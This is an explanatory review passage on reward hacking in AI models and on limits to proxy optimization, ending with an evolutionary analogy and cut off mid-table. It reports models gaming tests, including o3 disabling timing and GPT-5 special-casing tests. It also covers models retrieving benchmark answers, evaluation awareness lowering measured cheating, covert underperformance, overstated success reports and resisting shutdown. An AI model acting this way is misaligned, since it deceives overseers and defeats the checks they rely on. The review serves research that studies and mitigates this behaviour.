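METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) is an early account of leading commercial models exploiting their proxies. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, gave models software and AI-research tasks and looked for runs in which they beat the scoring instead of doing the work. In one task, o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, had to write a fast routine for a graphics chip. Its program found the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, disabled a step that the timer relied on, and returned that answer. The routine therefore appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast.

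METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI-research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 hacked in every run. The model was the same, so its capability can't explain the difference between the two benchmarks. METR suggests this was because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the software around the model was different.

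Ignorance of the intended goal doesn't explain o3's reward hacking, though it could explain older examples, such as an agent that plays a boat-racing game without knowing what a race is for. After o3 had planned the hack on the graphics task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. Asking it not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the figures for one task, on which o3 hacked in 80% of runs with the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, 70% when asked not to reward hack and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer had probably intended. Each wording had 20 runs, so the gap between 80% and 70% is two runs and could easily be due to chance.

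METR had the impression that o3 hacked substantially more than earlier models, but it did not measure how often different models hacked. Its report is therefore only weak evidence of a trend, though it is good evidence that a capable model may cheat often while recognizing that users would object.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Hacking rates on ordinary tasks are hard to compare across models because a better model has fewer chances to cheat. If a model solves 60% of its tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, it cheats on 20% of all tasks. A successor that solves 90% honestly and is just as likely to cheat on the rest cheats on only 5% of all tasks.

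Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid this problem by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real faults in public software projects, and LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written task. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong, while in the conflicting version, passing requires two different answers to the same question. They instructed agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed, so any pass counts as cheating.

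Across the eight models, the more capable ones generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. But among Anthropic's Claude models, the newer and stronger Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's models improved less from one generation to the next.

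The methods also varied by model. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 and o3 regularly used four methods, including special-casing, counting a test's calls to a function so that it could return a different answer the second time, and redefining when two values count as equal. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two contradictory answers.

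A cheating rate of this kind counts only successful cheats, so it depends on both how often a model tries to cheat and how often it succeeds. A model that tries on 60% of tasks and succeeds half the time scores 30%, which is lower than the 36% scored by a model that tries on 40% and succeeds 90% of the time. Failed attempts are common enough for this to matter. METR found many when it read o3's runs one by one, including some in which o3 searched for an answer file that did not exist. Zhong and colleagues also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software. Some of the rise in cheating rates with capability may therefore come from models getting better at cheating rather than more inclined to cheat.

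Instructions and the option to stop changed cheating rates as much as the choice of model did. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop if a test was wrong. o3's rate fell from above 85% to 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase that would end the task and call for a human, and GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 responded much less. Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to have depended on their having no accepted way to give up. This may also be why METR's request not to cheat had so little effect on o3, since it ruled out cheating without offering an alternative.

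### How the exploits change

Evidence that reward hacking changes form as models become more capable is stronger than evidence that it becomes more frequent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of hacking. At the first, a model exaggerates surface features that raise its score, such as length or a deferential tone. At the second, it reaches an acceptable answer by a shortcut and invents the reasoning. At the third, it exploits the weaknesses of a particular judge, and at the fourth, it tampers with the tests, tools or logs through which people observe it. Wang and colleagues expect models to move toward tampering as they become more capable. However, the order partly depends on what models can access, since even a very capable chatbot can't alter a test without access to files.

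Hiding tests from models has become a less reliable way to prevent cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from agents in 2025, successful cheating fell almost to zero, though honest performance also got worse. By June 2026, according to Rogero, METR had found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol building exploits into its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests.

Rogero collects other cases from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a harder version of SWE-bench, and judged that in 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving it. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that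 hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. Models from 2022 were not capable of such an attack.

Similar behaviour occurs outside benchmarks. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on live websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The research group Transluce found that agents in ordinary coding sessions often overstated their success or weakened checks on their work. Rogero reports that Transluce classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe cases.

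A list of incidents doesn't measure how often models exploit their proxies. Developers also now run agents for longer and with more tools, and they have closed many of the easy loopholes. When the Qwen team blocked commands that agents had used to fetch solutions, the agents tried others. An elaborate exploit can therefore result from better defences as well as from a more capable model.

### Comparisons within a family of models

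Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's models, and in several tests the newer model hacked less.

*Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates of reward hacking on impossible coding tasks and on impossible tasks that require operating a computer through its screen. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured cheating by a later pair of models in a honeypot, a task built to tempt a model into taking a shortcut. Peralice ran the task with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

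| Models | Task | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Impossible coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Impossible coding, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Impossible computer use | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview | Impossible computer use, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |
| Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | Honeypot | 57% | 34% |
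| Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 | Honeypot, told that it measures behaviour | 53% | 7% |

Every row shows a decrease. Much of Mythos Preview's improvement is in how it responds to instructions. On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 hacked more when told not to, while the same instruction cut Mythos Preview's hacking rate by more than two-thirds.

The fall in hacking between the two Fable models came with a clear gain in ability. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with different safeguards, and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results a computer can check. On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate. These results suggest that greater capability does not always bring more hacking.

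These results are less reassuring than they look, because Fable 5.2 may have recognized the honeypots as tests. Telling it that they were tests reduced its cheating by 27 percentage points, while telling Fable 5.1 made almost no difference. If Fable 5.2 cheats 57% of the time when it does not suspect a test, as Fable 5.1 did, and 7% of the time when it does, it would cheat 34% of the time overall if it suspected a test in 46% of runs. The whole improvement on that honeypot could therefore come from better recognition of tests, with no change in how the model behaves when it thinks the work is real.

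Nobody has shown that this is what happened, but other evidence makes it a serious possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports figures from Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator uses tools that read a model's internal states. The investigator found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. As cheema points out, Anthropic does not give the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Fable 5.2 still exploited the flaws in the scoring system of an ordinary programming task. Peralice calls the findings tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

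Anthropic's models have not steadily become better behaved. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026), that model was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing software exploits, but it behaved only about as well overall as Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

Recent evidence points toward more hacking by OpenAI's models. Rogero reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on its software tasks with the same set-up. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's capabilities. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested three companies' coding agents on programming problems. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both hacked explicitly, and Google's Gemini CLI misbehaved in a less clear-cut way.

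Studies that compare models from different companies disagree. Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same general trend, but the exception was Claude models. *SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark of long coding projects, found that more capable models hack less. Another 2026 benchmark, by Kunvar Thaman, found that models that do not hack on standard tasks may start hacking again on harder versions. That would explain some of the disagreement, because a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve, so more capable models would hack less on it.

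### Why capability never varies alone

Pan and colleagues could enlarge an agent's network without changing its reward, but commercial models differ in more than capability. Between releases, a developer may fix flawed training tests, add examples of honest failure, penalize cheats that a monitor detects, and extend the reinforcement learning. Some of these changes reduce hacking and others reinforce it. If a newer model hacks less than its predecessor, capability may have little effect on hacking, or it may have increased hacking while targeted training reduced it by more.

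Evidence from within a single training run is a little cleaner, because the developer and the starting model stay the same. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. The researchers trained o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and it did so more as training went on. But longer training gives a model both more skill and more reward for hacks it has already found, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of capability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a model that did worse work on some safety research without saying so. This underperformance grew during training, but OpenAI did not find the cause, so it is not a clean case of a proxy separating from its goal.

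Targeted training that penalizes detected hacking puts optimization pressure on the detected rate, which is a proxy for the actual rate. METR warned in 2025 that this could teach models to hack in ways a monitor misses, and cited experiments in which strong pressure had that effect. METR preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. Another technique, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that hacking is allowed, so that a successful hack reinforces following instructions instead of defying them. According to Rogero, it has worked better than penalties but still has gaps.

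Detectors miss enough cheats that a model could appear to cheat less only because its cheats are harder to catch. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to review successful cheats, the reviewers caught 86–89% on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. They missed one cheat because the agent justified it as backward compatibility. If a new model's cheats were half as likely to be caught as its predecessor's, the measured rate would halve even if the model cheated just as often. Peralice found a possible example. Some runs by Fable 5.2 that the grader had marked as cheating looked at first like grader mistakes, but closer inspection showed that Fable 5.2 had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

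A better experiment would train models of several sizes from one developer on the same flawed tests, for the same amount of reinforcement learning, and compare them on impossible tasks that resemble real work. The checklist experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues comes closest, and in it larger policies exploited the weak verifier about as much as smaller ones. But even the largest policy was much smaller than the models companies now sell, and the policies wrote answers instead of operating a computer.

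### Systematic and incoherent failures

Reward hacking is a failure with a direction, since it leads toward a higher score. A model may also fail in no particular direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask which kind predominates as models improve. They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

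Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the target, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the share of the squared error that comes from variance. If the target is 0, a model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9 and an incoherence of 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same squared error, but its incoherence is 1.

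Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small reasoning models from OpenAI and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, SWE-bench and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. The fact that hard questions take longer doesn't fully explain this, because when the researchers split the answers to each question into shorter and longer attempts, the longer attempts were more incoherent though about equally accurate.

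The effect of size was less consistent. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. Because total error was shrinking, variance could make up a larger share of it without larger models behaving more erratically overall.

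From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that capable systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. This counts against the view that every failure of a strong model serves some hidden objective. It is much weaker evidence against the concern that more capable models exploit their proxies more, because the researchers chose tasks whose objectives they believed had no meaningful flaw. On SWE-bench, they also defined error as failing the tests, so a program that passed by exploiting the tests would have counted as error-free.

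They say that a flawed objective could change the result. Suppose the flaw shifts a model's average result 1 unit from what its designers want, the model has no other bias, and its variance falls from 9 to 0.1 as it improves. Its mean squared error falls from 10 to 1.1, but the share caused by the flaw rises from 10% to 91%. Bias also needs a different remedy from variance. Averaging many attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number but does not change bias, so it would not have helped on the RE-Bench task where o3 hacked in every run.

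## Limiting how hard a proxy is optimized

A developer who can't remove the flaw from a proxy may still be able to stop optimizing before the flaw does harm. In many of the experiments described so far, performance on the intended goal improved for a while before it got worse. But it is hard to know when to stop without being able to measure that performance.

### Stopping when the path turns

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to derive a rule for when to stop optimizing a proxy. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its frequencies, so every reward has a direction in which it rises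 fastest. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how much the two rewards differ.

Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, this also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward. Each further turn slows the proxy's rise and makes a fall in the true reward more likely.

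Suppose the proxy is *x* and the true reward is *x* + *y*, so the directions in which they increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. The policy starts at (0, 0) and cannot cross the line 2*x* + *y* = 4 or go below *y* = −2. Optimizing the proxy first moves the policy to (2, 0), where both rewards are 2. The policy then slides down the line to (3, −2), where the proxy is 3 but the true reward has fallen to 1. If the line had been *x* + 2*y* = 2, sliding along it would have kept raising both rewards.

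The stopping rule requires a developer to supply an upper limit *θ* on the angle. Training stops when the next stretch would raise the proxy by less than sin *θ* per unit of distance, on a scale where moving straight toward the proxy gains 1. In the example, moving down the line gains 0.45 per unit, which is less than sin 45° (0.71), so training stops at (2, 0). Moving along the alternative line would gain 0.89, so training would continue. Karwowski and colleagues prove that no true reward within an angle *θ* of the proxy can fall before the rule stops training, and that at least one would fall if training continued.

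The rule has to be pessimistic because the developer doesn't know which of these rewards is the true one. If the goal had been *x* − *y*, also 45 degrees from the proxy, continuing to (3, −2) would have raised it from 2 to 5, but the rule would still have stopped training. Setting *θ* too low removes the protection. At 20 degrees, the threshold would be 0.34 and training would continue to (3, −2).

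Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. Designers don't choose proxies at random, so that rate is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The falls were larger when the proxy differed more from the true reward, and smaller for agents that gave little weight to the future.

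Given a correct angle, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward, depending on the type of world. In the four-fifths of cases without a fall, stopping early could only lose reward. In the rest, by the trend line, stopping early broke even when the fall it prevented was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies, though individual cases varied widely.

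A developer with an expensive way to evaluate the true reward could lose less reward by stopping early. Karwowski and colleagues suggest evaluating the true reward when the stopping point is reached, using the result to improve the proxy, and then continuing to optimize. They prove that this eventually reaches the best policy if each new proxy is closer to the true reward and the gap shrinks toward zero.

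### Penalties for leaving a trusted policy

Developers of language models more often rely on a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), the penalty slows training and limits how much the model can learn. The teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks where a fixed rule checks the answer. Dropping it is riskier when a learned model judges the answer.

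Ackermann and colleagues propose penalizing steep slopes in the score instead, which steers training toward regions where small changes to the model barely change its score. They argue that reward hacks are often narrow peaks in the score. In one run, a small model learning mathematics from a language-model judge began to exploit the judge just as the slope increased, and its true performance collapsed. With the penalty, the model kept improving. But this method can't be relied on when the proxy is wrong over a broad, flat region.

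Laidlaw and colleagues start from the idea that designers trust a proxy because it works for behaviour they have seen. They call a proxy *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r*, a number above zero, across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Elsewhere, the proxy can be wrong by any amount. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

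From this definition they derive a guarantee. It measures the distance between the new policy and the base policy by the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)},$$

where *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are how often the new policy and the base policy encounter situation and action *x*. If the proxy rises by *g* standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

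standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. With a divergence of 4, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees nothing, because the formula gives −0.25. A correlation is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − *r*²) is its sine, so this is essentially the threshold of Karwowski and colleagues again, with distance measured from the base policy.

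Chi-squared divergence increases much more than KL divergence when a model makes rare behaviour more common. If a model goes from an even split between two answers to giving one of them 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.64. If it instead raises the probability of an answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is only 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is 100. A model can use this second kind of shift to defeat a KL penalty when scores have heavy tails.

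Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations a policy reaches with those the base policy reaches, whereas the usual KL penalty compares only the two policies' choices in each situation. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step makes choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

The table shows how much of the possible improvement each penalty achieved, where 0% is the base policy and 100% is a policy trained on the true reward. In the tomato simulation, a robot should water plants but can earn extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every plant look watered.

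| Simulation | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic | 1% | 11% |
| Glucose | −3% | 86% |
| Tomatoes | 18% | 124% |

The 124% figure is possible because training on the true reward didn't find the best policy either. In the pandemic simulation, even the better penalty allowed little improvement, perhaps because good policies there are far from the base policy. These results also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose it that way. The developer could instead calculate a strength from the theory, but that requires an estimate of *r*.

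In a follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies did better in the worst case than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. Assuming a lower correlation makes the policy more cautious, but the policy also follows the proxy less. Neither guarantee covers situations the base policy never encounters, because a correlation measured under that policy gives no information about them.

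### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a simpler limit in 2015. A *quantilizer* starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks them by proxy score. It then picks at random from the top share *q*, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. A 10% quantilizer therefore makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the expected harm of any kind, including kinds nobody has thought of, is at most ten times as high. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, adds that no other strategy with the same limit achieves a higher expected score.

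Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely plans does 1,000 units of damage and the rest do none. Choosing a plan at random does 1 unit of damage on average. If the harmful plan has the highest score, a maximizer always picks it and does 1,000 units of damage. A 10% quantilizer chooses at random from the 100 highest-scoring plans, so it picks the harmful one one time in 100 and does 10 units of damage on average.

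If proxy scores are normally distributed, the limit on cost grows much faster than the score.

| Share sampled from | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest expected cost, relative to the trusted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 times |

Best-of-*n* sampling has the same kind of limit, because the chance of getting a harmful answer among *n* samples is at most *n* times the chance of getting one from a single sample. The best of ten samples has an average score of 1.54, slightly below the 10% quantilizer's 1.75.

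A quantilizer is only as safe as the trusted distribution it draws plans from. If one in 1,000 of those plans leads to disaster and the disastrous plans all score in the top 1%, a 1% quantilizer, which picks at random from that top 1%, chooses a disastrous plan 10% of the time. *Embedded Agency* compares the trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe, but leaves open where such a distribution would come from.

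MIRI also acknowledges a problem when ordinary actions have very high or very low value. Suppose half of a person's plans lose 100 and half gain 120, for an average gain of 10. The expected loss, counting gains as zero, is 50, so a 10% quantilizer's limit is 500, which is more than any plan can lose. If the proxy misses what makes the good plans good, the quantilizer might choose only bad ones. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that a guarantee on overall performance requires a cap on how much the proxy can understate an action's value. Without that cap, only imitating the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

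Repeated choices weaken the limit much further. If a disaster requires six particular choices, and a trusted policy makes each one independently 10% of the time, it makes all six only one time in a million. A 10% quantilizer that handles each choice separately could make all six every time. Its total expected harm stays within ten times the trusted policy's if the harms of separate choices add up, but can exceed that if the harm depends on the combination of choices.

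Applying the quantilizer to whole sequences of choices restores the limit but loses most of the benefit. Over 100 independent choices with normal scores, the average gain per choice falls from 1.75 standard deviations to 0.18.

Carey tested quantilizers trained on recordings of people playing three games. In one, the goal was to make a one-legged robot hop forward, and the proxy was how far it leaned. An agent that maximized the proxy leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizing agents in all three games. However, a quantilizer clearly beat an agent that imitated all the recordings only in the hopping game, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One reason may be that strict selection leaves few recordings to learn from. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings would be about four.

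### Changing the proxy and stopping when things get worse

A developer could also change the proxy before it fails. Neth discusses a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy keeps changing so that it always tracks the features where extra resources would add the most and the least utility, while the other features stay constant. Under their compactness condition, this process leads to the best possible state.

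The method works quickly in the content service example, where revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being start at 7. Optimizing revenue plus diversity brings both to 5. Optimizing engagement plus well-being then brings those two to 5 as well, and utility reaches its maximum of 20. But this requires measuring diversity and well-being, the features that were hard to measure. Neth objects that the method requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but all of them may omit the same feature.

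Neth's more modest proposal, "chill optimization", requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling. The developer optimizes the best available proxy, stops when true utility starts to fall, and looks for a better proxy. In Neth's two-feature example that starts at (3, 3), stopping at the first decline would leave utility at 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. The method doesn't guarantee an improvement, because utility may fall from the start.

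Even the direction of change can be hard to observe. Neth points out that harm may be delayed, and that utility may fall for unrelated reasons or because of other people's actions. In the Texas schools, the effect on earnings at 25 appeared only about a decade after the exams, so officials who waited for it would have stopped far too late.

The method also works only if the system lets people stop it. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks this problem is easier to solve than finding the right proxy for every state of the world.

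### What the limits cost

A limit that does not distinguish a brilliant strategy from a harmful one with the same score will restrict both. If a trusted model finds a correct proof once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer based on it will find one at most once in ten million attempts. MIRI expected such methods to reduce "both the benefits and the risks" of very capable systems.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limiting optimization is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution on every task. The paper prefers training agents over a short horizon, as Farquhar and colleagues did, because this need not reduce performance on short tasks. Agents trained this way may still miss long-term plans that people would have welcomed.

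A little optimization helps when the proxy correlates positively with true value across the policies a developer starts from, as in the Goldilocks' law of Marklund and colleagues. The dispute is over how much further to optimize such proxies. The case for a strict limit is strongest where failure would be severe and hard to reverse. It is weaker where a computer can check every answer, and some developers have already dropped the KL penalty in that setting.

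## Human drives, genetic fitness and contraception

People eat because they are hungry and have sex because they desire it, seldom to leave more descendants. Biologists nevertheless explain both drives by their past effects on reproduction. Early humans and their ancestors who sought food, sex and social standing, and who cared for their children, tended to leave more descendants, who inherited these drives. The objects of these drives were therefore proxies for genetic success, which is why some writers on AI cite them as a precedent. Natural selection has no intentions, so genetic success is a "goal" only in the sense that selection preserved whatever promoted it.

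Biologists call this kind of success *inclusive genetic fitness*. It counts an organism's own offspring and also the extra offspring that its help allows relatives to raise, weighted by how closely related they are. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping a relative can spread if

$$rB>C.$$

Here *C* is the number of children the helper gives up, *B* is the number of extra children the relative raises, and *r* is their relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. If a woman gives up one child and her sister raises three more as a result, *rB* is 1.5 and *C* is 1, so the gene would spread. Nieces and nephews who would have been born anyway don't count toward *B*.

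### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that selection built because it promoted reproduction. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, which leaves open whether the trait still promotes reproduction.

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides developed this idea into an account of human behaviour. They argue that people are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Selection built mental mechanisms over many generations, and those mechanisms now respond to whatever surroundings a person lives in. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) gives the example of a woman named Susan who salts her eggs. In their view, it is better to ask how the human taste for salt works, and how it fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the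 Pleistocene, which ended about 12,000 years ago. They consider it a mistake to ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness.

They doubt that any mind could contain the goal of having as many offspring as possible. This is too strong as a claim that nobody can adopt such a goal, since a man could donate sperm for that reason. It is more plausible as a claim about evolved drives, because the number of a person's descendants becomes known too late to guide behaviour, whereas hunger and warmth provide immediate feedback.

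A mechanism of this kind can fail when its surroundings change. In Israeli kibbutzim (communal settlements), adults raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and the children later showed little sexual interest in one another. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) attributes this to a mechanism that prevents incest by treating early shared childhood as a sign of kinship. The sign was reliable when children who grew up together were mostly siblings, but in the kibbutzim it ruled out suitable partners.

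Other evolutionary researchers expected behaviour to fit present conditions more closely. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that much of the variety in social behaviour within a species could come from one underlying rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Tooby and Cosmides object that a researcher can always add constraints until any behaviour looks like the best way to reproduce. Rich societies are a harder test for Dunbar's rule, because people who followed it would presumably use their wealth to rear more children.

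### How the links weakened

Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire without conceiving. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, measured the effect in a representative sample of French Canadian men. In many species, high-ranking males have more offspring, but among these men social status was unrelated to the number of children. Pérusse then estimated the men's potential fertility from how often they had sex. Status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in this estimate. Pérusse concluded that higher-status men would still have many more children if it were not for contraception and monogamy.

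Researchers observe how many children men have, but they calculate potential fertility for a world without contraception, where the same men and their partners might have behaved differently. The link between success and reproduction also persists in some places. *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers using IQ scores from military conscription tests. Relative to men with an IQ of 100, those in the lowest group had 0.58 fewer children and those in the highest had 0.14 more. IQ is not the same as status, but the result shows that higher IQ can still go with having more children where contraception is widely available.

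Sugar is a different case because people now satisfy the drive with something new. For most of human history, sweetness signalled ripe fruit or honey, which were scarce and rich in energy. A can of cola contains about as much sugar as two apples, with none of the fibre, and people can buy one at any hour. The taste for sweetness now leads many people to eat in ways that harm them. Much of that harm, such as diabetes, comes after people have had their children, so the taste works against good nutrition more clearly than against reproduction.

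In the third case, the drive and its object stay the same, but pursuing that object has a different result in a new environment. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan argues that people evolved to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children, and to limit their families when more children would threaten that wealth and status. In the past, children with more wealth and status were more likely to survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, nearly every child survives and few people are too poor to have children. But parents can spend almost without limit on schooling and other advantages, so the same motives now lead them to have fewer children, with no compensating gain in survival or later reproduction.

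*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of evolutionary explanations, lists Kaplan's account separately from the one based on contraception. The timing of the decline suggests that contraception can't be the whole explanation. Fertility began to fall in Europe in the 19th century, long before the contraceptive pill, according to the United Nations Population Fund's *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025). Couples must already have had reasons to want smaller families and some way to have them.

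Some evidence on costs fits Kaplan's account. Lawson and Mace (2010) found that among British families, poorer and less educated mothers reported the greatest economic cost from having a second child, but each further child appeared most expensive for relatively wealthy and well-educated mothers. In *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) find that fertility has recently fallen mainly in poor and middle-income countries and among women with less money and schooling, and that none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

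### Small families in Sweden

Having fewer children does not always mean having fewer descendants. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that an organism that reproduced at the maximum rate would not succeed in practice, because parents also have to invest in the offspring they have. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, found evidence in 18th- and 19th-century Finnish church records of a trade-off between the number and quality of offspring. Some researchers have suggested that small modern families work the same way over a longer period, so that two well-educated, prosperous children might eventually produce more great-grandchildren than five poorer ones.

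In *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested this on 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929, using Swedish registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. To estimate a person's long-term fitness, they multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then added up the results. For example, four grandchildren who could each expect 1.5 more children would add 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.5.

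The table compares people who grew up in families of one or two children with people from families of seven or more, after adjusting for the parents' social position and other early circumstances.

| Outcome | Difference for people from small families, in standard deviations |
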